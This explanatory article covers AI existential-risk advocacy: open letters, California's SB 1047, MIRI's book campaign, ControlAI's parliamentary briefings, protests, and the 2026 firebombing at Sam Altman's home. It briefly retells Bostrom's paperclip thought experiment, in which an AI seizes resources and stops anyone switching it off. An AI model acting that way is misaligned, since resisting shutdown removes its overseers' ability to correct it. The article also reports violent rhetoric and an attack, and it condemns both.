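# Extinction Warnings and Broad Coalitions in AI Policy Advocacy

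## How the fear of AI catastrophe became a political cause

Existential-risk advocates want governments to reduce the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will kill humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. For years most of them worked out of public view. Since 2023 they have published open letters, sponsored bills, protested outside company offices and spent heavily on elections. They disagree about whether to state their fear outright in public or begin with present harms, which people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs, harm to children, deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) and the costs of data centres. Most of the evidence on which approach works comes from the United States and Britain, and groups with a stake in the answer produced much of it.

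### What the advocates fear

The worry centres on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several leading companies openly aim to build it. Advocates argue that nobody yet knows how to make such a system's aims reliably match human ones, and that a system with other aims could destroy people without hating them. The Edinburgh Futures Institute retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone gives a powerful AI the harmless-sounding goal of making as many paperclips as it can. The AI would have reason to take whatever metal, energy and land it could reach, and to stop anyone who tried to switch it off.

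Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, gave the starkest version of the warning in TIME in March 2023. He wrote that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He added that humanity would get only one try, because nobody would survive a first failure to learn from it. Many other advocates put the odds much lower, and some expect a gradual loss of control rather than sudden death. The term "existential risk" covers both extinction and permanent, severe disempowerment.

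Advocates turn to governments because they doubt that any one company can stop alone. Yudkowsky described researchers who expect a catastrophe but keep working because they think others would carry on if they quit. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, makes a similar point in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025). He said he sympathised with the heads of AI companies, who are "stuck in this race to the bottom", and hoped that the US government would step in.

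### Believing and acting

Four terms help to separate the things a political message can do, and a campaign for a pedestrian crossing on a busy road illustrates them. The campaigner's leaflet could lead with children walking to school or with the cost of accidents, and whichever aspect she puts first is her frame. Persuasion is a change in what people believe or which policy they favour, as when a neighbour reads the leaflet and comes to support the crossing. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important, and the neighbour may still be much more concerned about the rent. Mobilisation is a change in what people do, such as signing a petition, calling an elected official or voting on the issue. The neighbour can sincerely tell a pollster that the road is dangerous and still not attend the council meeting about it.

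AI politics has the same gap. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Yet a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. John Sherman, who runs the advocacy group AI Risk Network, told Transformer that the task was no longer to convince people that superintelligence is bad. "It's about persuading people that they can make a difference," he said.

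### From closed doors to open letters

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a New York Times best seller in 2014 and brought the fear, previously discussed on blogs, to a wide readership. It also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, which became one of the leading companies in the race to build advanced AI. This was an awkward result for people who had worried that publicity would start such a race.

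Many of them already preferred to talk privately with researchers, company executives and officials, and regarded the general public as a distraction. According to Transformer, they reasoned that a small group of very capable people might prevent disaster by working quietly, and that closed-door meetings mattered more than press coverage. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through quantitative reasoning, supplied much of the early money and talent. Some people in the field doubted this approach. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts from around 2024, one of the main complaints was that the community was too insular.

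The first big public step came in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The letter warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs, and "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000, but no major company paused. O'Brien notes that Musk was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

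Yudkowsky refused to sign and explained why in a TIME article published on 29 March. He thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs with no exception for armies, a ceiling on computing power that would fall over time, and a treaty whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Opponents attacked that line as a call for violence. In notes added over the next two days, he answered that he meant lawful force by states, as with any treaty or law, and that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. But he had said that allied countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. Some people became campaigners after reading the article, including Sherman, a video producer in Baltimore who had known nothing about AI.

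Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, took nearly the opposite approach with its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS wanted to make the worry easier to voice and to show experts who shared it how many others did. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, the climate writer Bill McKibben and several professors at Chinese universities. Leaders of Meta did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction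 Statement Press Release* (2023).

The sentence made extinction a respectable topic but left open what anyone should do about it. It doesn't mention a pause, a law or an agency, which probably explains how company heads could sign it only weeks after ignoring the call to stop.

Governments adopted part of the language that autumn. Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and acknowledged "unintended issues of control", but did not mention extinction. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, one reader noted the omission but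 still graded the wording "maybe B+". The British government also told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a state body for testing models.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* counts that institute among the achievements of the "inside game", along with President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 and some of the testing and transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. President Trump later rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its law.

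### California's SB 1047

The first major American fight over a law to prevent AI catastrophe took place in California in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, applied to companies that spent at least $100 million training a model or $10 million modifying one. It would have required them to test the model's ability to enable critical harm (CalMatters, 2024) and to take "reasonable care" to avoid severe harm, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in property damage (Fortune, 2024). A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the work.

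Three groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the political arm of CAIS), the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. Their allies formed a broad coalition, an alliance of groups with different worries about AI that back shared demands. The sponsors' own press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists supporters including the service workers' union SEIU, the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, more than 180 artists and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies. Anthropic judged the bill good on balance, and Musk praised it. In the release, the sponsors described the danger as attacks on critical infrastructure, automated crime, and chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, and did not use the word "extinction".

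The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress as opponents of the bill. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI also opposed it. The legislature passed the bill anyway, by 32 votes to 1 in the Senate and 48 to 15 in the Assembly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that the bill covered models according to their size and cost. He argued that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security, and that large models would face strict rules even for basic tasks. He nevertheless agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur."

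In the same message, Newsom noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. That contrast is only weak evidence in favour of a present-harms strategy, because SB 1047 also imposed direct duties on the richest companies in the state and drew organised opposition from them. Newsom then convened an expert working group on the largest models, and Wiener introduced a new bill, the subject of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

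### The turn to the public in 2025

By 2025 some of the people most associated with the closed approach had started appealing to the public instead. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares went on tour with it. A few activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because, he told Transformer, a short protest he had attended was too easy to ignore.

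On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a new statement, far more demanding than the 2023 letter. Its signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably. More than 700 people had signed at launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and by August 2026 the institute was reporting 134,015 signatures.

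Hinton and Bengio signed again, but FLI had also sought signatories outside the field. "In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds," Tegmark told O'Brien. The Trump ally Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, evangelical leaders, and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Tegmark also wrote to the heads of the major American AI developers, though he did not expect them to sign. The preamble covered a similarly broad range of concerns, starting with economic obsolescence, moving through lost liberties and national security, and ending with extinction.

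### The label "doomer"

Opponents, journalists and sometimes advocates call people who fear an AI catastrophe "doomers". The word is older than the AI debate. Barry Popik, who collects dated examples of American words, found it was rare before 2005, when it spread on internet forums about peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon decline and bring the economy down. Posters there sorted one another into optimists, moderates and doomers, who thought civilisation was finished. When an active campaigner claimed the name, one member replied "you are a fighter, not a doomer", reasoning that nobody who thought effort was futile would work so hard.

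That objection applies to AI as well, since people who lobby for a treaty evidently think something can still be done. The meaning of "doomer" has stayed loose. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts how its author had assumed the word meant someone who puts the probability of catastrophe above about 80%, then asked around at a party and heard several other definitions. The post also describes "doomer" as a name used mostly by outsiders that echoes the dismissive "OK boomer".

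The word "doomer" reached a larger audience in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman as chief executive. *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*, an Economist article also carried by Al Majalla, described Silicon Valley as split between "doomers", who see an existential risk in unchecked AI and want stricter regulation, and "boomers", who play the danger down. By that definition, someone can be a doomer without thinking disaster is likely. The same week, *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) reported the venture capitalist's fury at the "doomer" movement.

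A few people accept the label "doomer". Emmett Shear called himself one in a post reproduced by Dazed, three months before OpenAI's board made him interim chief executive during the crisis. He also said he favoured faster progress on nearly everything except human-level general AI. Others dislike the word. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Jon Wolfsthal, a signer of the 2025 statement with a background in national security, who objected to casting the issue as a fight between "so called doomers and optimists".

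### The four positions and the main organisations

Yudkowsky, Soares and their allies think advocates should say plainly that AI could kill everyone, because people will not accept drastic measures without understanding the reason for them. Coalition builders such as Sherman, and Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, would start with jobs, children and data centres and move from there to the larger danger. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, opposes building a mass movement because he expects it to push for bad policies and waste experts' credibility. Critics of the alarm itself see it as hype for AI companies' products, a distraction from present harms or, in Andreessen's word, "propaganda".

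The organisations below appear most often in the dispute. Several are super PACs or run them, and their descriptions follow Gage's *The AI factions* (2026). Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

- Center for AI Safety: research and advocacy non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement.
- Future of Life Institute: think tank behind the pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement.
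- Machine Intelligence Research Institute: Yudkowsky and Soares's group, which now campaigns in public.
- PauseAI: protest group that seeks a pause in development and bars its members from illegal action.
- Stop AI: a separate protest group opposed to superintelligence.
- Encode Justice: youth advocacy group and co-sponsor of SB 1047.
- Humans First: political advocacy group that organises around everyday worries about AI.
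- Leading the Future: pro-industry super PAC network with money from Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
- Public First: network with Anthropic money that supports pro-regulation candidates in both parties.
- Guardrails Alliance: super PAC with money from AI-industry employees and teachers' unions.
- Tomorrow Together: super PAC under Democratic campaign veterans that attacks candidates it considers too close to the AI industry.

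## The case for saying plainly that AI could kill everyone

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote the fullest defence of bluntness in mid-2025, while he and Eliezer Yudkowsky were preparing to publish their book. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) urges people who fear an AI catastrophe to say so "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. Soares was mostly arguing with people who shared his fear and had told him that he was too attached to honesty to admit how much influence it lost.

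### Soares's argument

Soares argues that listeners pick up on embarrassment, so an advocate who mentions extinction as if it were shameful teaches them to treat it that way, while one who treats it as an obvious threat is more likely to get a serious hearing. He also suggests appealing to authority by asking anyone who scoffs what they know that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. This works less well on people who know that experts disagree. When Soares claimed in the comments that hardly anyone who had studied the question thought the chance of danger was really small, another commenter reported meeting educated sceptics who put it at 1% or less.

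Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iran build nuclear material. The official replied that AI able to improve itself could wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. Soares concluded that advocates were holding back their concerns from politicians who were already voicing greater ones.

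Soares also thinks a mild message hides the reason for strong policy. His example is SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. One drafter, a friend of his, thought the veto proved him wrong, since a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson from what politicians were saying about regulation. Senator Ted Cruz talked about falling behind China, and J. D. Vance about regulation protecting large tech firms from new competitors. Those are normal objections to regulating an industry, and neither man seemed to have heard that the people asking for rules feared for everyone's lives. Soares thought the bill gave them little reason to suspect it, because it asked for annual reports, which people who expect everyone to die don't usually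 request. A listener who notices that the request doesn't match the fear may decide that something is "fishy".

SB 1047 is a weaker example than Soares suggests. The bill would have required more than reports, and Newsom, who decided whether to sign it, acknowledged the danger of a catastrophe but objected to the bill's design. Soares concedes that he and his friend each interpreted the episode to fit what they already believed.

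The last step, which Soares leaves mostly implicit, is that the danger of extinction could justify a demand as large as the one he and Yudkowsky make, to stop the race to superintelligence. Concern about chatbots and children is a good reason to support age limits, but not a treaty that would stop some of the world's richest companies from pursuing their main goal. Andrea (2026) makes the point explicitly in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, written for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. Andrea argues that preventing superintelligence will take money, diplomatic leverage and sustained attention, and that countries without "genuine understanding and conviction" will not commit these resources or stay vigilant as circumstances change. This is the most persuasive part of the case because it doesn't depend on how people feel when they first hear that AI could kill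 everyone. But it assumes that people need the true reason early on, whereas coalition builders think it can come later.

Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem, which advocates can do politely. An advocate can tell a senator that he needn't agree, offer to explain, and cooperate in the meantime where their interests overlap. Advocates also don't need to be nearly certain of doom to follow the advice. One reader who disagreed with Soares about many things liked this part of his advice and suggested an equally forthright position, that the threat is real and society should be doing more about it. Soares objects to statements that conceal the speaker's own view, such as talking about terrorists and bioweapons when one mainly fears superintelligence, or presenting the danger as a remote possibility with huge consequences when one thinks it is substantial.

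Another commenter argued that people dislike hearing a contested claim presented as obvious, because it suggests that the speaker thinks they are stupid or has misjudged how many others agree. They then become less willing to say what they really object to. The commenter advised stating the concern plainly while acknowledging that much of it might not be obvious to the listener. Soares agreed that speakers should usually consider what the other person believes, and said he did not want anyone to pretend to be certain.

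As evidence that bluntness works, Soares pointed to early reactions to the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. The two men also did well with people they could reach through slight personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. Soares acknowledged that few celebrities replied to their cold emails, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

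The endorsements show that some accomplished people outside the field are not put off by a blunt warning. But people who agree to endorse a book tend to be sympathetic to it, and their praise cannot show that a milder book would have done worse. Soares's friend from the SB 1047 fight admitted being surprised by the endorsements but noted that a message that worked in 2025 might still have failed in 2023.

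### The book as a campaign

According to Transformer, Yudkowsky, Soares and their circle have recently, and begrudgingly, turned to the general public. Soares had noticed that officials in Washington responded well to blunt talk in private meetings, and he told Yudkowsky that the time was right for a book. Its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its thesis. Whether that much certainty is warranted and whether it is effective are separate questions.

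Soares openly treated the book as the centre of a campaign. About two and a half months before its release in September 2025, he asked supporters to pre-order it, because early orders could put it on the best-seller lists, which would affect whether the subject got national attention. If all went well, he wrote, politicians, journalists "and your neighbor" might be taking extinction seriously by the end of the year.

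Getting politicians to repeat in public what they said in private proved harder. Soares wrote that some members of Congress had praised the book to him but that none would yet endorse it. He and Yudkowsky kept trying after publication, and in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. By September, according to a TIME report relayed in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* (2026), Sanders was preparing to introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The law firm thought the bill unlikely to get far in a Republican-majority Congress. The meeting may have helped, but Sanders has built his politics around opposing unaccountable billionaires and had his own reasons to listen.

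### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The best record of the blunt message in use comes from ControlAI. In December 2024 its staff began writing to British parliamentarians they had never met. They offer each one a briefing on extinction risk, "without mincing words" as Andrea puts it, and then ask for public support. Members of the public can also email their representatives through ControlAI's online tools, but those emails probably account for only five to ten signatures.

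*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), a forum post by the user lgonza and a colleague, counts 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff recruited them through more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting, roughly 48.5% went on to sign.

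The statement the politicians signed is milder than what they heard. On extinction, the signatories only report that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk a global priority. In their own voice, they say that specialised AI is good for growth and public services, while superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They also ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. A politician could sign all of this without believing that AI might kill everyone, and without wanting a ban.

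The supporters' reasons are mixed too. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who helps lead the campaign, spoke to Ahmed for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) about both the threat to humanity and Britain's reliance on American and Chinese AI models. She defined success partly as serious investment in British AI.

ControlAI's supporters have since asked for more. In March 2026, 11 MPs from three parties backed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who drafted it with ControlAI's input, introduced a bill in September, written by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence outright. The bill would create criminal offences with possible prison sentences, restrict work that leads towards superintelligence, and oblige the government to seek a global ban.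 Sobel told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control. He also appealed to sovereignty, urging colleagues to "take back control".

*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. If most of them had signed the earlier statement, a large share of ControlAI's Westminster supporters moved from a mild pledge to a very strong one within months. This is the best sign so far that politicians will follow the argument to its conclusion. But the government said the bill was not the right approach, and private members' bills like Sobel's rarely become law. Parliament had scheduled the second reading for 13 November. On 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026)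 announced a debate led by Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP whom ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists as a supporter.

ControlAI has much less access than the AI industry to the people who make government policy. In the post, lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

The same post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. Zero Hour, a climate group, took about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, with a sympathetic press and a wealthy chairman. Both writers of the post belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped found, ControlAI commented on their draft, and they recommend that donors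 give ControlAI more money.

Even if their figures are right, the results could be due to ControlAI's method rather than its message. ControlAI met politicians one at a time and asked each for something specific, and nobody has sent a similar team to brief the same people about jobs or deepfakes. One campaign in the comparison is also evidence for broad coalitions. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which led to Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, brought together more than 100 organisations and got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs.

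### Small crowds

Street protest has so far been the weakest part of the plain-speaking campaign. Stop the AI Race, a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, drew at most a couple of hundred people. The speakers included Soares and Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch. Transformer describes the crowd as earnest, mostly male and nearly all white, with esoteric placards such as "IT'S SMART ENOUGH".

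The protesters wanted the heads of AI companies to commit to a pause on condition that everyone else paused too. This request is strangely cautious for people who think everyone may die, and it fits poorly with Soares's warning about demands that don't match the danger. But it has a practical purpose, because company heads often say they can't stop while their rivals won't, and a conditional promise would take away that excuse.

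PauseAI calls for a pause in AI development, and its US branch welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept that solution. Its protests have often been very small. Elmore said this was because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". If she is right, advocates who use the plain message will have trouble recruiting protesters even if they persuade more people.

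### Does such language invite violence?

Anyone who believes that a handful of companies are about to kill everyone might conclude that burning down an office is the lesser evil. Opponents of extinction warnings have long raised this worry, which was hypothetical until April 2026, and Yudkowsky's 2023 line about airstrikes on data centres gave them something to cite.

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outer gate alight. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors allege he struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested two other people within 48 hours over shots fired at Altman's house, but they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

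The evidence suggests that fear of extinction motivated Moreno-Gama. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) quotes the federal complaint, which says he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction". The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, says in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that the document's first part, titled "Your Last Warning", advocated killing AI executives and investors. A report carried by KRDO says he had also talked about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

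His lawyers say he was suffering from acute psychosis and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. At a bail hearing in May, the judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in custody, citing the danger to the public and how long he had prepared (Courthouse News, *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Even if he was psychotic, the content of his fear may have come from what he had read.

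Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and also faces federal charges that carry up to 20 years in prison. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout. On 8 July a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). No court had tried the allegations at that point.

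He had little known connection to organised activism. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) confirms that he joined its public server on Discord, an online chat service, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. According to the group, none explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He held no role in the group and attended no events. PauseAI banned him, and both PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. Some Silicon Valley figures still accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Altman called fear about AI "justified" but asked everyone to tone down the rhetoric and tactics.

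Advocates have sometimes made the accusation easier to make. The Center for AI Safety once hired John Sherman, now a leading coalition builder, as its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him little more than two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he said the right response to the companies' race would be to go to their labs and "burn them down". The center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public, once it understood the risk, would reasonably want to shut the work down.

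The center had itself warned of extinction in 2023, so it evidently distinguished between describing a danger and describing an attack. Most advocates would make the same distinction. The worry is that some listeners will accept the description of the danger and work out an attack for themselves.

### The peaceful outlet and the radical flank

PauseAI replies that silence would be more dangerous. Frightened people look for something to do, and without a movement some of them will act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. In November 2025, Stop AI became worried that one of its members might be a danger to himself or others, so it alerted security staff at the major AI companies and issued a public warning. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reproduces the warning. The episode supports PauseAI's argument because a man acting alone would have no group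 to raise the alarm about him.

Moreno-Gama's history is harder to reconcile with this argument. He had found the peaceful outlet, and its moderators had warned him, but he had never joined a campaign. His case could show that such outlets fail, or that he never really used one.

Transformer compares AI campaigners with climate activists, who have described existential stakes for decades without the violence one might expect if such talk reliably radicalised people. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, but AI campaigners describe a faster death caused by a few named companies, which makes the targets more obvious. Many of the people who cheered the attack online came from outside the AI safety world and seemed angry at powerful executives, so an advocate who stopped talking about extinction and campaigned against billionaires instead would still risk encouraging violence.

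Researchers know more about how extreme acts affect a cause than about what provokes those acts. They call the part of a movement with more extreme demands or tactics its radical flank. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, told Transformer that a radical flank can benefit everyone by drawing attention to an issue, or can taint the whole movement, particularly through violence. She gave the example of Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation and helped more moderate groups win policy changes.

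Experiments support part of this case. In two online studies of the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found in 2022 that reading about a faction that used radical tactics made people more supportive of a moderate faction in the same movement, because the moderates looked less radical by comparison. In 2024, Markus Ostarek and colleagues, including Rogers, reported a similar pattern after a real protest. After Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway, people who became more aware of the group also tended to become more supportive of the more moderate Friends of the Earth.

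These studies found benefits for groups that people could tell apart from the radicals. Friends of the Earth is old and familiar, but PauseAI is small and could easily be mistaken for the radical flank. Online commentators were soon calling the suspect a "PauseAI activist". In the 2022 experiments, radical tactics made other groups look more moderate by contrast, but radical demands alone did not, so calling for a ban on superintelligence may do little by itself to make milder regulation look moderate.

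## The case for starting with jobs, children and data centres

Many coalition builders share Soares's fear of extinction but doubt that it will ever draw large crowds or decide an election. Parents already worry about chatbots, workers about their jobs, and residents about data centres being built nearby. A campaign that begins with those worries can reach people who would never attend a protest about superintelligence, and the coalition builders think it can still lead to rules that reduce the risk of extinction.

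### Why extinction might leave people cold

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the psychological case. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which surveys public opinion on AI, so they have a professional interest in the kind of campaign they recommend. They accept that the existential danger is real. They are puzzled that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet three years of prominent warnings have produced no mass movement. They blame three habits of mind.

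One argument against leading with extinction is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people reminded that they will die protect themselves from the anxiety by clinging to whatever gives their lives meaning, such as their country, religion or self-esteem. In the standard experiment, some people write about their own death and others about a neutral topic, such as watching television. After a few minutes on an unrelated task, they rate the author of an essay that praises or attacks the United States. In a 1994 study, Americans who had written about death favoured the pro-American author more strongly than those who had not. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a phrase like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention but then triggers these defences, so most people dismiss it.

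The evidence for this barrier is poor. *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, reports that 21 American labs repeated the 1994 experiment with more than 2,200 people. About half the labs followed advice from the original researchers and the rest designed their own versions, to test whether expert help makes a replication more likely to succeed. Neither group reproduced the effect, so the replications couldn't answer that question. The pooled difference between people who wrote about death and everyone else was 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero.

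Three critics, including a researcher from the 1994 study, replied that the effect reappeared if one counted only labs with at least 40 people in each condition. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then reanalysed the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to include, and most results were evidence against the effect. Klein and colleagues still warn that a failed replication cannot prove the effect was never real. Their labs collected data around Donald Trump's first election, and one of the original researchers had said they would not run the study at such a time.

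Later work has mostly added to the doubts. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, report five more failures, one of which comes unusually close to the AI case. They asked 47 people to write about all human life suddenly ending, and found no overall difference between that group and others who wrote about dental pain or losing their friends and family. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, examined a related claim, that thoughts of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect across 64 results was small to medium, but it shrank or vanished when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. These doubts are about what people do once they are thinking of death. The theory's first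 step has held up better. In *Registered Replication Report*, 22 labs in 11 countries confirmed that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind.

Even if the defensive reaction is real, it may not apply to AI warnings. Treger and colleagues recount that researchers who support the theory explained an early failure by suggesting that blatant reminders of death work less well than subtle ones. Soares and Yudkowsky's title is about as blatant as a reminder can be. The theory also predicts that frightened people will cling more strongly to their existing views, so someone who already distrusts technology companies should become more hostile to AI, which is what the campaigners want.

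Exponential growth bias has better evidence behind it. People tend to underestimate how large something becomes if it keeps doubling, and experiments since the 1970s have found this even in highly educated people who know about the bias. Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and this limit doubles every six months. Someone who sees it go from one hour to two and assumes it will keep rising by an hour every six months will expect 11 hours after five years, but doubling gives 1,024 hours. Trippenbach and colleagues think this bias is why *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, got media attention but felt unrealistic to most people.

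The paper offers no evidence, however, that the bias is what stops people from acting on AI. The bias would mainly distort people's estimates of when superintelligence might arrive, and a person can believe that such a system would be dangerous without guessing the date. It should also lead people to underestimate future job losses, yet jobs are one of the themes the paper recommends.

The remaining barrier is that extinction warnings don't connect to people's own lives. In classic memory experiments, people remembered a word better after deciding whether it described them than after thinking about its meaning or sound. Psychologists call this the self-reference effect. Trippenbach and colleagues extend it beyond memory to what people engage with in the first place, and point out that nobody has been taken apart by "swarms of nanomachines".

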